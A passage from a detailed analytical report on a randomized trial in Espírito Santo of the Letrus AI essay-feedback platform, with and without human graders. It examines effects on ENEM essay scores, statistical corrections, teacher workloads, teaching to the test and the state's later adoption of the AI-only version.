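| Official ENEM essay | 27% | −2.5 | +0.1 |
| Students' questionnaire | 17% | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| Teachers' survey | 12% | +2.6 | +7.6 |

In the student data, all the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The economists could not identify individuals in the ENEM data, so they compared the number of essays from each school with its April enrolment. Even if the groups were missing equal numbers of students, different kinds of students could be missing from each. Ferman and colleagues therefore also compared the students who did write the essays, on characteristics such as age, sex and parents' education, and again found no significant overall difference between the groups. The results include students who wrote only one of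 the essays, using that score, but leave out those who wrote neither, who may have responded differently to the platform.

Teachers' answers about their workload deserve less confidence than the essay scores. Of 324 teachers, 274 answered the survey, and those in the AI-plus-graders schools were less likely to do so (p = 0.08). If the busiest teachers in these schools didn't answer, the survey would overstate how much time teachers there had.

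Few students had the chance to change schools to get the platform, because Sedu announced the lottery's results more than two months into the school year. In control schools, only 1.2% of the students enrolled in October had not been there in April, and the figure was about the same in the other groups. For the state-run essay, the economists counted students under their April school even if they had since moved.

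### What teachers knew

Teachers did not know that they were part of a randomized trial with two versions of the platform. Letrus staff travelled around the state's regions to give two-hour introductions. To keep teachers from finding out about the trial, they divided the schools at each stop between two rooms, one for each version. Each presenter dealt with only one version, so that nobody would mention the other by accident. The sessions drew 257 people from 101 of the 110 schools. Only a third were teachers, and Letrus invited those who had missed the sessions to train online.

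As a result, teachers in the AI-only schools had no reason to think they had been given the cheaper product. But teachers with the platform knew that it was new and that Sedu was keen for them to use it, which could explain some of the difference from the control schools. The platform also came with a timetable of five practice essays, while control schools carried on as usual. The trial therefore compares Letrus and its timetable with ordinary teaching. A fourth group, whose teachers set the same five essays without the software, would have shown the effect of the timetable alone.

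### Who used the platform

Sedu encouraged teachers to use Letrus but did not require it. More than 95% of them had their classes submit essays through the platform for each of the five tasks, and the rate was similar for both versions. These rates show no sign that teachers avoided the automatic marks, as Ferman and colleagues had feared they would, even late in the year, when teachers had seen many of them. The rates do not measure whether teachers looked at the results afterwards or discussed them with their classes.

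For each task, 75% to 80% of enrolled students submitted an essay, again with no significant difference between the versions. These figures come from the platform's records, so they do not depend on students' memory or honesty.

Students in the AI-plus-graders schools had to return to the platform about three days after submitting an essay to see their mark. About 70% of those who submitted an essay for the first task returned. The share fell slightly over the next three tasks and was half for the last one. Among all enrolled students, a little over half saw the graders' work on the first task and about four in ten saw it on the last.

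The comparison between the versions includes students who never looked at their marks. Counting them suited Sedu's decision, since the state would have paid for those marks too. But equal gains from the two versions would not show that a grader's comments are useless to a student who reads them. Ferman and colleagues doubt that unread marks explain the similar results, because students in the AI-plus-graders schools were more likely to call the comments on their essays very useful. Enough of them must have read the graders' comments to notice a difference in quality.

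## Effects on essay scores, published in 2020 and 2021

In the November 2020 version of their working paper, Ferman and colleagues reported that both versions of the platform raised essay scores by 0.094 standard deviations. The standard error was 0.030 for the AI-plus-graders version and 0.028 for the AI-only version. In the 1,000 redrawn lotteries, a difference that large appeared about five times for the AI-plus-graders version and three times for the AI-only version, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result.

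One standard deviation is about 176 points, so the gain is 16.5 points out of 1,000. J-PAL gives 17 points in its 2024 case study. The figure of 16 comes from rounding the effect to 0.09 before multiplying. The 95% confidence interval for the AI-plus-graders version is 0.094 ± 1.96 × 0.030, or 0.035 to 0.153 standard deviations, which is 6 to 27 points. The AI-only interval is slightly narrower, at 7 to 26 points. These conversions are approximate because the 176 comes from the 2018 exam and about half the scores in the trial come from the state-run essay.

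The trial was slightly more precise than the economists had projected when they registered it. With these standard errors, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations, rather than 0.1.

The two identical estimates are not independent, so neither replicates the other. Both compare schools that had the platform with the same 68 control schools. If the control schools happened to have a bad year, both estimates would be too high by a similar amount.

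### The gain by competency

The economists also estimated the effect on each of their three groups of competencies. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. The p-values come from the working paper and are corrected for multiple tests.

| Outcome | AI-plus-graders version | Corrected p | AI-only version | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full essay | 0.094 (0.030) | 0.005 | 0.094 (0.028) | 0.006 |
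| Syntactic competencies | 0.066 (0.026) | 0.056 | 0.056 (0.023) | 0.064 |
| Analytic competencies | 0.042 (0.028) | 0.152 | 0.061 (0.025) | 0.048 |
| Policy proposal | 0.161 (0.034) | 0.006 | 0.143 (0.037) | 0.005 |

All six estimates for the groups of competencies are positive, and five are significant at the 5% level before correction. After correction, three appear to pass: the policy proposal in both versions, and the analytic competencies in the AI-only version. The last, at 0.048, should not count, because Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that fails. The uncorrected values are 0.001, 0.001, 0.014, 0.016, 0.032 and 0.152. The third, multiplied by four, is 0.056, so it and every later value fail, and only the gains on the policy proposal are significant at the 5% level. The working paper multiplied each value separately without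 applying the stopping rule, which gave 0.016 × 3 = 0.048 for the fourth.

The paper's tests therefore do not fully support its conclusion that both versions improved every dimension of writing. Small gains on language and argument are still more likely than none, since the estimates are all positive and most fall just short of statistical significance.

The policy proposal carries one fifth of the essay's marks but accounted for nearly half of the improvement. Its marks had a standard deviation of 48 points in the trial schools in 2018, so the gains come to roughly 8 points out of 200 with graders and 7 without. The same conversion gives about 4 points for the two syntactic competencies combined and 4 to 5 for the two analytic ones combined. Both official graders award marks in steps of 40, so an average gain of 7 or 8 points would result if about one student in six, or one in five, moved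 up a full step and the rest stayed where they were.

The 2018 grading software had also marked this competency least accurately. Ferman and colleagues call it the most sophisticated skill in the exam, because a proposal has to follow from the argument before it and requires some creativity. They were surprised that the effect was so large, and even more surprised that it hardly depended on human graders. But students who had averaged 66 out of 200 could gain a lot by remembering the elements that the official criteria require, and the scores do not show whether they did this or thought harder about public policy.

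### How large is a gain of 17 points?

In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (2020), the education economist Matthew Kraft proposed calling an effect small if it is below 0.05 standard deviations, medium if it is between 0.05 and 0.20, and large if it is 0.20 or more. He based this scale on randomized trials that measured achievement with standardized tests. In *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (2022), David Evans and Fei Yuan found a median effect on learning of 0.10 standard deviations among randomized trials in low- and middle-income countries. The Letrus effect is medium on Kraft's scale and very close to that median. Its confidence interval includes some effects that Kraft would call small but none that he would call large.

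Those comparisons may make the platform look slightly more effective than it is. Students practised the same kind of essay that the economists used to measure success, whereas many education trials use general tests of reading or mathematics. Programmes usually improve the skills they train more than broader skills. The gain is also modest given that the programme lasted most of a school year and assigned five essays.

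Ferman and colleagues accept that their effects could look small compared with others in the literature, but give reasons for valuing them more highly. They argue that people respond most to language teaching before adolescence, so a gain at ages 17 to 19 is harder to achieve than the same gain in primary school. This is plausible, but the research they cite is about human development in general and does not show what a typical programme achieves with final-year students.

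Their point about the unit of measurement is more persuasive. Essay scores vary much more than multiple-choice scores. In the trial schools in 2018, the standard deviation was 176 points for the essay, 86 for mathematics and 66 for the language test. A gain of 16.5 points is therefore 0.09 standard deviations on the essay, but it would be 0.19 on the mathematics test and 0.25 on the language test. Universities compare candidates' points, and if a university gives equal weight to the five scores, 16.5 extra points on any of them raise a candidate's average by 3.3. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations on the language test would count as large on Kraft's scale, but it would raise a candidate's average by no more than the 0.09 gain on the essay.

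Some of the spread in essay scores also comes from inconsistent marking. This increases the standard deviation, so a real improvement in writing looks smaller when measured in standard deviations.

The economists prefer to measure the effects against the gap between public and private schools, and they estimate that both versions closed 9% of it. The trial schools' figures give a similar result. If private schools scored 43% above the trial schools' 2018 average of 476, the gap would be 205 points, and the gain of 16.5 points would be 8% of it. The claim that the platform closed 20% of the gap in policy proposal scores is harder to reproduce. If private schools scored 80% above the trial schools' average of 66, the gap would be 53 points, and a gain of 7 or 8 points would be about 14% of it. The economists used national data for the gap, which may explain the difference.

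Much of the private-school advantage comes from family income and parents' education, which no essay platform could be expected to change. Closing 9% of the gap in one year with software is therefore a respectable result, though about nine tenths of the gap remains.

An effect of 17 points is ordinary for an education trial, but points on this exam have unusually direct consequences. The effect could matter a great deal, but only to students just below the cut-off for a university course. The trial's first results do not show how many students were close enough to benefit, because Riva and colleagues left university enrolment to follow-up papers.

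### Did the human graders make no difference?

The evidence that the two versions worked equally well is much weaker than the evidence that each of them worked. Among the 110 schools with the platform, students in the AI-plus-graders schools scored 0.006 standard deviations, or about one point, higher than those in the AI-only schools. The standard error was 0.042, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.076 to 0.088, or from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 16. Within that range, the graders could have cancelled most of the platform's benefit or nearly doubled it.

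Riva and colleagues had registered a smallest detectable difference of 0.1 standard deviations, but with a standard error of 0.042, the smallest difference the comparison could detect was about 0.12, or 21 points, which is more than the whole effect of the platform. The comparison was this imprecise even though it adjusted for the software's score for each student's first practice essay, which they had expected to make it more precise.

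A result that is not statistically significant shows only that the data are compatible with no difference. To show that the graders made no difference that mattered, researchers would have to decide how small a difference is too small to matter, then rule out anything larger. If Sedu had been willing to ignore differences of up to 0.05 standard deviations, or 9 points, the usual test would require the 90% confidence interval to fit between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.08, so the trial does not rule out larger differences in either direction.

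If the graders truly added nothing, a trial would need a standard error of about 0.017 to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect larger than 9 points. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of schools, so the trial would have needed about six times as many, or more than 600 schools with the platform. Espírito Santo has only 276 state schools with secondary classes, so no trial of this design within the state could have been large enough.

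In the introduction to the working paper, Ferman and colleagues write in one passage that they found evidence that the graders did not improve the platform's effectiveness, and in another that they found no evidence that the graders improved it. These claims are inconsistent, and the figures support only the second.

J-PAL makes a related mistake in its summary of the results by competency. It reports that the AI-only version raised analytic scores by 0.06 standard deviations and that the AI-plus-graders version did not affect them. The estimates were 0.061 and 0.042, and only the first passed the uncorrected significance threshold, but a direct comparison gave a difference of 0.011 with a standard error of 0.039. A reader of the summary could conclude that human graders made the teaching of argument less effective, which nothing in the trial supports.

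The results for individual competencies also show no clear benefit from the graders. They should have helped most with the skills that software is worst at assessing, but the estimated difference in their favour was only 0.021 standard deviations on the policy proposal (standard error 0.047), and it was slightly negative on the analytic competencies. Each of these estimates is as uncertain as the overall one, so none of them rules out a useful contribution from the graders.

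A government can choose between the versions without proof that they are equally effective. The graders' fees came to 17.50 reais for each student who wrote all five essays, and the best estimate of the graders' added benefit is one point. On that basis, the AI-only version is the sensible choice. But the estimate is uncertain. If the true benefit were near the top of the interval, the state would be giving up 16 extra points per student to save about US$4 in fees, which would be a low price for that gain.

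Students in both versions had their usual Portuguese teacher, and the human graders were strangers working online, so the trial did not test whether software could replace teachers.

### The overlap with the exam topic

The last practice topic on the platform happened to resemble the topic of the 2019 ENEM essay. If students reused an example or a whole policy proposal from their practice essays, part of the platform's effect would be due to this coincidence and would not recur in a year with a different topic.

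Ferman and colleagues analysed the two essays separately and found similar effects on both, though with less precision than when they combined them. Because the state-run essay was on an unrelated topic, this suggests that the overlap did not produce the whole gain. They found no significant difference between the two versions of the platform on either essay (p = 0.54 for ENEM and 0.70 for the state-run essay).

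This is good evidence that the gain did not come only from a lucky choice of topic, though the topic may still have contributed. The paper does not report a test of the difference between the two essays, and because each estimate uses only half the data, an extra 5 points on the ENEM essay would have been almost impossible to detect.

The ENEM results also serve as a check on the state-run essay results. A sceptic might discount a gain that appeared only on the state-run essay, because the economists had helped to arrange that essay and it mattered less to students than ENEM.

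### Which students gained

The economists had also planned to compare the effects on different groups of students. The clearest pattern concerns how well students were doing in Portuguese in April, before the programme began:

| Portuguese score in April 2019 | AI-plus-graders version | AI-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.044 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.041) |
| Second quarter | 0.154 (0.060) | 0.120 (0.049) |
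| Third quarter | 0.119 (0.056) | 0.123 (0.048) |
| Highest quarter | 0.145 (0.066) | 0.101 (0.053) |

The weakest quarter of students gained 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations, and the other quarters gained 0.10 to 0.15. These estimates must rely on the state-run essay because the economists could not link ENEM scores to individual students' earlier results. That leaves fewer data for each group, and the differences between the quarters are not statistically significant (p = 0.16 with graders and 0.20 without). For the weakest students in AI-only schools, the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.11, which includes both no gain and the average gain across all students. The trial therefore does not establish whether the weakest students benefited less.

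This matters for reducing inequality because, if the pattern is real, the platform brings most public-school students a little closer to private-school students while the weakest fall further behind their classmates. Seeing the pattern in both versions of the platform adds less support than it seems to, because both were compared with the same control students.

Other differences were smaller or less consistent. Girls gained about 0.11 standard deviations and boys 0.07 to 0.08. In AI-only schools, students from families with below-average incomes gained 0.14 and the rest 0.10, but in schools with graders the two groups gained nearly the same amount. White and Asian students gained almost the same amount as other students in the AI-only version, and any difference in the version with graders could easily be due to chance.

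There is only weak evidence that the AI-only version helped more where teachers had heavier workloads. Its effect was 0.182 standard deviations where teachers had more classes than the median and 0.060 where they had fewer, as one would expect if the software mainly relieves overloaded teachers. But the p-value for the difference was 0.099, and this was one of twelve such comparisons. Even if no groups differed, about one of the twelve would produce a p-value below 0.10 by chance. The AI-plus-graders version, which relieved teachers of even more marking, showed no such pattern.

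The estimated effects on essay scores were largest for students on a full-day timetable, at about 0.30 standard deviations in both versions, compared with 0.08 to 0.09 for other students. The paper reports a p-value of 0.999 for this difference in the AI-only version. That cannot be right, because the estimates are 0.300 and 0.080, with standard errors of 0.089 and 0.037, which would give a p-value of roughly 0.02 if the two groups were independent. The difference would still be insignificant after correction for twelve comparisons, but a later trial could reasonably examine full-day schools again.

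### The working paper since 2020

The second version of the paper appeared on 17 February 2021 with a new title about teachers' tasks. In the abstract, Ferman and colleagues again report that both versions of the tool significantly improved scores and that the graders did not make it more effective. They add that students thought more highly of the feedback when graders were involved. They also give more weight to teachers, arguing that they made up for some of the software's limitations by focusing more on personal discussions with students.

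The main estimates seem not to have changed in the revision. J-PAL bases its summary on a version dated March 2021, and the effects it reports for the full essay and for the separate competencies match those in the November 2020 version when rounded to two decimal places.

No journal had published the study by December 2026. EconPapers' *Details about Bruno Ferman*, a bibliography updated on 1 December 2026, lists both versions as working papers. The page usually links his other working papers to the articles they became, but it shows no article for either version.

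Peer reviewers might well have caught the incomplete Holm correction and the impossible p-value for full-day schools. Neither error affects the main estimate of 0.094. That estimate is based on assignment by lottery and an outcome that the economists named before they had the scores, and people outside the company marked the two essays it uses. Other researchers have had little opportunity to recalculate it, though. Riva and colleagues had not made the data public when they last updated the trial's registration, in December 2019.

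## What changed in classrooms, and what students did not learn

Before they had results, Ferman and colleagues listed several ways the platform might raise essay scores, besides freeing teachers to talk to students about their writing. Students might practise more or aim higher. They might get more comments on their essays, get better ones, or get them sooner. Teachers might learn more about where their classes were weak. To see which of these happened, the economists added questions for students to the state's standardized exam and used the telephone survey of teachers, which took place after ENEM.

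About 14,000 students answered the questions three weeks before ENEM, so the figures leave out any essays they wrote in the final weeks. They had to recall essays from the whole school year, and the count was capped at ten.

### More practice, much of it on the platform

The table gives the average answer in control schools and the difference in schools with each version of the platform:

| Students' answers, October 2019 | Control schools | AI-plus-graders version | AI-only version |
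|---|---|---|---|
| Practice essays written | 4.9 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Essays with individual comments | 3.4 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Essays with a mark | 3.7 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| Marked essays discussed with the teacher | 2.3 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Found the comments somewhat or very useful | 81% | +7 points | +6 points |
| Found the comments very useful | 44% | +6 points | +1 point |

Students with the platform wrote about 30% more practice essays. The standard errors are around 0.2 essays, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

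The increase is smaller than the number of essays students wrote on the platform. For each of the five tasks, 75% to 80% of enrolled students submitted an essay, or about four essays per student. If these had all been additional, students would have written nearly nine essays in total, but they reported a little over six. They therefore wrote only two or three outside the platform, about half as many as control students. For every ten essays on the platform, students wrote six or seven fewer elsewhere.

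This calculation is approximate, because the platform essays come from Letrus's records and the totals from students' memories. The limit of ten essays may also hide some extra practice by the keenest students. Even so, the platform seems to have replaced about half of teachers' own assignments. Ferman and colleagues correctly conclude that it did not replace them one for one, because the total rose.

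Teachers in control schools said they had assigned an average of 16.5 ENEM essays during the year, more than three times as many as students said they had written. Teachers with the platform reported about the same number. The economists trust the students' reports more, because they found many of the teachers' numbers implausibly high and because students do not write every essay they are assigned. Some teachers may also have added up the essays from several classes.

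If teachers did assign the same number of essays in all the schools, students with the platform must have completed more of them. That is possible, since the platform showed teachers which students had started an essay and which had finished. The two surveys are too far apart to test this.

### Comments and conversations

Control students received comments on 69% of the essays they wrote, compared with 73% to 76% for students with the platform. The platform therefore increased the number of essays with comments mainly by getting students to write more.

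The platform probably changed where comments came from much more than how many essays received them. Students with the platform reported comments on about 4.7 essays. If they counted all four of their platform essays, they received comments on fewer than one other essay, compared with 3.4 essays in the control schools. Some students with human graders never opened their results and may not have counted those essays. Even so, teachers in the platform schools probably commented on fewer essays than they would have without the platform.

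Although the software's comments were ready-made, 45% of students in AI-only schools called the comments they received very useful, compared with 44% in control schools. Each student gave a single rating for all the year's comments, including any from the teacher, so these figures do not show that students rated the software as highly as a teacher.

Human graders improved students' opinion of the comments on their essays. About half the students in AI-plus-graders schools called the comments very useful, 6 percentage points more than in the control schools, and this difference remains clearly significant after correction for multiple tests. The 5-point difference between the two versions of the tool is less certain, with a p-value of 0.02 before correction and 0.12 after it.

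Surprisingly, the comments students liked better did not produce measurably better essays. Students may value a personal remark without being able to use it in their next essay. The graders' comments may also have helped, but too little for the trial to detect. Or the speed of the AI-only version may have made up for the lower quality of its comments.

The trial can't show how much speed matters, because the faster version also had the plainer comments. Testing speed alone would require a third version that delivered the software's comments three days late. The economists also didn't ask students how long they usually waited for a teacher's comments.

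Students with the platform also discussed about 35% more essays individually with a teacher than control students, who discussed 2.3. Ferman and colleagues had reasoned that this number would stay the same or fall if teachers left essay practice to the platform. It rose with both versions of the platform, which is good evidence that teachers stayed involved.

Most of the rise in discussions with teachers, however, came from students writing more essays. Teachers were not noticeably more likely to discuss any particular essay. Control students discussed 47% of the essays they wrote, and students with the platform discussed 49% or 50%. Among essays that received a mark, the share discussed was slightly lower with the platform, at 57% to 59%, compared with 62% in the control group.

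### Did teachers gain time?

In its summary of the trial, J-PAL writes that teachers "shifted their work hours" from routine tasks, such as looking for spelling mistakes, to non-routine ones, such as helping individual students. On a later page for policymakers, J-PAL adds that the tool eased teachers' workloads. The teachers' answers in the November 2020 version of the working paper do not clearly show either change.

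Teachers in control schools spent 6.1 hours a week marking essays. Marking took an estimated 28 minutes less in schools that used the AI with human graders and 16 minutes less in AI-only schools, but the standard errors were 45 and 49 minutes, so there may have been no reduction. Teachers in control schools spent 3.1 hours a week supporting students individually. J-PAL claimed that this time increased, but the estimates were 43 minutes lower in AI-plus-graders schools and 21 minutes lower in AI-only schools, and these differences were not statistically significant either.

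Ferman and colleagues also calculated the share of working time that teachers spent on non-routine tasks, defined as preparing lessons and supporting individual students. It was about 2 percentage points higher in both groups of platform schools. This fits J-PAL's account better, but both confidence intervals include zero, and Ferman and colleagues found little support for a change in how teachers divided their hours.

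The students' reports can be reconciled with the teachers' hours. There were 324 teachers for about 19,500 final-year students, or about 60 students each. An extra 0.8 or 0.9 conversations per student would mean about 50 more for each teacher between April and October, or roughly two a week. At five minutes each, these would take ten minutes a week, far too little for a survey of this size to detect.

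The marking hours are more puzzling, because a platform that took over half of students' practice essays should have saved teachers more than half an hour a week. Teachers may have checked the platform's marks or kept marking essays from younger classes. The survey may also have been too imprecise to detect real savings, since the confidence intervals for both versions include a reduction of nearly two hours a week.

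The clearest sign of relief for teachers is in how they rated the time they had to teach writing, grammar and literature, on a scale from 1 (very insufficient) to 5 (more than sufficient). For writing, 23% of teachers in control schools gave the lowest rating, as did about the same share in AI-only schools, compared with 9% in AI-plus-graders schools. An index of the three ratings rose by 0.26 standard deviations with human graders and by 0.02 without them.

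The evidence that teachers felt less rushed when paid graders marked some of their students' essays is thin, though the effect is plausible. The economists tested these ratings with one-sided p-values, which cover only chance differences in the expected direction and so are about half the usual size. Even so, the p-value for the combined index rises from 0.043 to 0.086 after correction for multiple tests. The direct comparison between the two versions was not significant either.

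The uneven response to the teachers' survey adds to the doubt. Ferman and colleagues used a method called Lee bounds to check how much it could matter. Control teachers had answered more often than those with human graders, so the method removes the surplus, about one in twelve control teachers. One calculation removes those who gave the highest ratings, and the other removes those who gave the lowest. The effect on the combined index ranges from −0.17 to 0.44 standard deviations. For writing alone, the effect stays positive, at 0.10 to 0.52 points on the five-point scale, but the standard error on the lower figure is 0.23.

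The same problem affects the hours teachers worked outside school. Teachers with human graders reported 1.2 fewer hours a week than teachers in control schools, who reported 6.1. The working paper calls this difference marginally significant, but the p-value of 0.12 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.23. The bounds on the difference run from 1.3 fewer hours to 1.0 more.

In the February 2021 version, Ferman and colleagues argue that the mix of teachers' tasks shifted towards non-routine work, citing the increase in conversations. This claim is more careful than J-PAL's, since the mix can change without a measurable change in hours. Teachers probably wrote fewer comments and had somewhat more conversations, but no one measured how long they spent on each essay or what they talked about.

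J-PAL also suggests that teachers in AI-only schools did some of the work that paid graders did in the schools that had them, which would explain why the two versions had such similar effects on scores. If so, students in AI-only schools should have discussed more essays with their teachers. They discussed 0.14 more essays on average, but the standard error was 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The explanation is plausible, but the trial offers little direct support for it.

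### Ambitions and knowledge of students

The surveys give little evidence that the platform worked by raising students' ambitions or teachers' expectations. In control schools, 73% of students planned to continue their education in 2020. The share was about 1 percentage point higher in schools with the platform, a difference well within the range of chance. Teachers in control schools expected 41% of their students to get into higher education. This figure was 5 points higher in AI-plus-graders schools and 2 points higher in AI-only schools, each with a standard error of about 4 points.

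Teachers don't seem to have learned much more about their students either. An earlier description of the trial in the AEA RCT Registry suggested that summaries of common errors might help teachers adapt their lessons. Control teachers rated their own knowledge of their students' strengths and weaknesses in writing at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and teachers with the platform rated theirs almost the same.

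The economists asked teachers to predict their students' average ENEM essay score. In control schools, the predictions missed by an average of 86 points. The error was 30 points smaller in AI-only schools, with a standard error of 22. This difference is not statistically significant, but it would be a useful improvement if a larger study confirmed it. Teachers in AI-plus-graders schools, who saw marks from people, predicted no better than control teachers.

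### Other writing and other subjects

On the day of the state-run essay, students also wrote a narrative about a special moment in their lives. They first read a definition of biography and extracts from two biographies. CAEd set and marked this exercise as well. The economists wanted to know whether practice for ENEM would improve writing in general, or whether students would get so used to one format that they did worse in another.

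The researchers also combined reading and language test results from ENEM and the state's exam, and did the same for other subjects, including mathematics, physics and chemistry. The effects below are in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | AI-plus-graders version | AI-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative essay | −0.001 (0.035) | 0.041 (0.044) |
| Reading and language tests | −0.007 (0.021) | −0.001 (0.023) |
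| Other subjects | 0.001 (0.021) | 0.005 (0.019) |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The estimates for reading and other subjects are also precise enough that their confidence intervals exclude any loss greater than 0.05 standard deviations, or about 3 points on the ENEM language test. This is not surprising, because writing one or two extra essays in a school year takes little time away from subjects like mathematics.

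These results also count against some other explanations for the higher essay scores. If stronger students had moved to the schools with the platform, or if the platform had made students more motivated to do well in ENEM overall, scores in other subjects should have risen too.

The narrative essay results are harder to interpret because there was only one such essay and the estimates are less precise. Ferman and colleagues call the effects negligible and say they can reject even small harm. But the interval for the AI-plus-graders version runs from −0.07 to 0.07, so a loss slightly larger than what Kraft would call small is still possible. The interval for the AI-only version runs from −0.05 to 0.13, which includes a gain as large as the one on the ENEM-style essays.

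With these standard errors, the trial could reliably detect an effect on the narrative essay only if it was at least 0.10 to 0.12 standard deviations. There was little reason to expect one that large. The platform improved spelling, agreement and cohesion, which are useful in any kind of writing, by only about 0.06 standard deviations on the ENEM-style essays. Scores on a narrative essay would reflect some of that improvement, but also skills the platform did not teach, such as how to tell a story. The trial could therefore easily have missed a small general improvement in students' written Portuguese.

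### Did the platform teach to the test?

The pattern of gains suggests that much of what students learned was specific to ENEM. The largest improvement was on the policy proposal, which students would have no reason to include in a story or a letter. They had practised this format five times on a platform that checked whether they had named someone to carry out their proposal.

One objection is that Sedu gave students exam coaching in the name of literacy. Some universities use other kinds of writing, including narratives, in their own entrance exams. The trial gives no good reason to expect higher marks on those exams, and it doesn't show that students will write better reports or emails at work. Because university places are limited, a gain in exam technique alone may change who gets a place without making anyone a better writer.

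The programme's purpose was to help students with ENEM, and J-PAL describes the platform as designed mainly for final-year public-school students preparing for the exam. Part of private-school students' advantage on the essay is probably exam technique, and teaching it in public schools makes the competition a little fairer, even if it does nothing else. The usual drawback of such coaching is that students neglect other subjects, but the trial found no sign of this.

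The second view is more convincing as a judgement of Sedu's programme, which aimed to improve ENEM essays and did so without measurable harm to other learning. The objection is stronger when people cite the trial as evidence that AI feedback teaches students to write, because the narrative essay is the most relevant result for that claim and shows no clear benefit. A fairer test of the claim would use several kinds of writing and enough schools to detect a gain of 0.05 standard deviations.

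### Software, extra practice or teachers

The software came with its own schedule of essays, so the trial measured the effect of the whole package on scores, not the effect of each part.

The results fit two explanations equally well, extra practice and better or faster feedback, as well as many mixtures of the two. Students wrote about 1.4 extra essays and gained 16.5 points. If the software's comments were useless and the whole gain came from writing more, each extra essay would be worth about 12 points. If the extra practice was useless and the feedback improved what students learned from each of their six essays, a benefit of less than 3 points per essay would produce the same total.

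Comparing students within the platform schools would not solve the problem, because the lottery did not determine which students practised a lot or talked to teachers often, and those students were probably keener to begin with.

Researchers could add a group of schools that follow the timetable without the software. They could also randomly assign the number of essays each school writes on the platform. If, for example, schools assigned eight essays did no better than schools assigned four, extra practice would be unlikely to explain the gain.

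The teachers' contribution is just as hard to isolate, because Portuguese teachers used the platform in lessons at every school that had it. Ferman and colleagues think it more likely that the software worked because teachers made up for its weaknesses than that it worked regardless of what they did, since students had more conversations with teachers and improved even on skills that the software could not judge well. But students could also have learned to write a better policy proposal from the platform's checklist and ready-made comments, without a teacher's help.

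Other research gives some support to the economists' view. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of AI in testing and feedback, automated writing feedback tends to work less well for younger students, especially when generic or separate from the rest of their writing lessons. Letrus's comments were fairly generic, but teachers used the platform as part of their Portuguese course. The students in Espírito Santo were also older, so the review's finding may not apply to them.

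If a state gave students a login and left them to practise at home, it would be running a different programme from the one tested. Ferman and colleagues say it is not obvious that the software would have the same effect without teachers and lessons, and they suggest future research on this question.

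## 2020 to 2026: Espírito Santo adopts the tool and other states follow

Sedu used the trial's results to justify buying the AI-only version from 2020, according to J-PAL's summary. In 2022 the department announced that every final-year student in the state's public schools would get the platform, and cited its effect on test scores. J-PAL reported in an August 2024 case study that the programme was part of the state's budget and the final-year curriculum.

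### Did the results come before the purchase?

ICTworks presents Espírito Santo as a government that tested a product before buying it, which is accurate for the statewide programme. Students wrote the two essays in October and November 2019, the economists published their first version in November 2020, and Sedu made its announcement in 2022.

The date of the first purchase is less certain. J-PAL counts students who enrolled on the platform from 2020, and that school year was nearly over when the working paper came out. Sedu, a partner in the trial, may have seen early results, or it may have kept the platform going before it had any. Enrolment also doesn't prove that the state was paying. The Lemann Foundation had supported the platform's introduction in 2019, and public secondary schools in Campo Grande, a city in another state, had it free for a year in 2021, according to *Avaliação da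 escrita mediada por plataforma digital*.

Fairly few students seem to have used the platform before it went statewide, judging by J-PAL's totals. More than 100,000 enrolled from 2020 to 2024, including over 28,000 in 2024. If 2022 and 2023 had about as many each, only some 16,000 enrolled in 2020 and 2021 together, fewer per year than the 12,000 who had the platform in the trial. This estimate is rough because the 100,000 total is rounded. Sedu's figure of more than 60,000 students since 2019 looks inconsistent with J-PAL's, but it fits if the department gave it around 2022. The total by then would have been about 56,000, with 12,000 in the trial, 16,000 in the next two years and 28,000 in the first statewide year.

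Most of the spending therefore probably came after the evidence was public, whatever happened in 2020. But the support for this order of events comes largely from J-PAL, which supported the trial and encourages governments to act on such research. J-PAL's two accounts omit the date of the first payment, the price per student and the method of purchase (such as an open tender or a direct award), all of which the contract would show.

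### Why Sedu left out the graders

According to J-PAL, the AI-only version was chosen because it had achieved similar effects at a lower cost and because officials thought prompt feedback was important for keeping students engaged.

At 17.50 reais per student, graders' fees for 28,000 students would come to 490,000 reais a year, or about US$119,000 at the exchange rate the economists used. The actual saving in fees would be smaller, because Letrus paid graders by the essay and many students did not write all five. If 60% of students submitted each essay, the fees would come to 294,000 reais. However, these figures use 2019 rates and leave out the cost of recruiting and supervising graders.

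Finding enough graders might have been a bigger obstacle than paying them. If all 28,000 students wrote an essay in the same week, marking them at ten minutes each would take about 4,700 hours. Letrus would need nearly 200 people marking full time to return the results within three working days. In 2019 it could supply graders to only 55 schools. Spreading the essays over several weeks would help, but the state would still depend on many temporary graders five times a year.

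The share of the total cost that Sedu saved can't be calculated without the price of the software. If a licence cost 35 reais per student, dropping the graders would cut the total by a third. If it cost 175 reais, the saving would be one eleventh, and the case for accepting any loss of quality would be weaker. The price is also needed to compare Letrus with other uses of the money, such as hiring more Portuguese teachers.

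The trial only partly supports the argument about speed. Prompt feedback may have led more students to read the comments on their essays, since many never came back for the graders' results, but there is no sign that it led more students to write.

### Fewer students wrote essays

J-PAL reports that an average of 50% of students across the state submitted essays in 2022 and 60% in 2023, compared with 75% to 80% in the trial. It does not explain exactly how Sedu or Letrus calculated the later averages, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is large.

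No trial has measured the platform's effect since it went statewide. As an illustration, suppose that students who submit essays gain the same amount as in 2019 and the others gain nothing. An average gain of 16.5 points with about 77.5% submitting means a gain of about 21 points for each student who submits. The average across all students would then fall in proportion:

| | Students submitting essays | Average gain across all students |
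|---|---|---|
| Trial, 2019 | 75–80% | 16.5 points (0.094 SD), as measured |
| Whole state, 2022 | 50% | About 11 points (0.06 SD), illustration |
| Whole state, 2023 | 60% | About 13 points (0.07 SD), illustration |

The uncertainty in the original estimate also applies here. For 2022, the 95% interval for the AI-only version would fall from 7–26 points to about 4–17.

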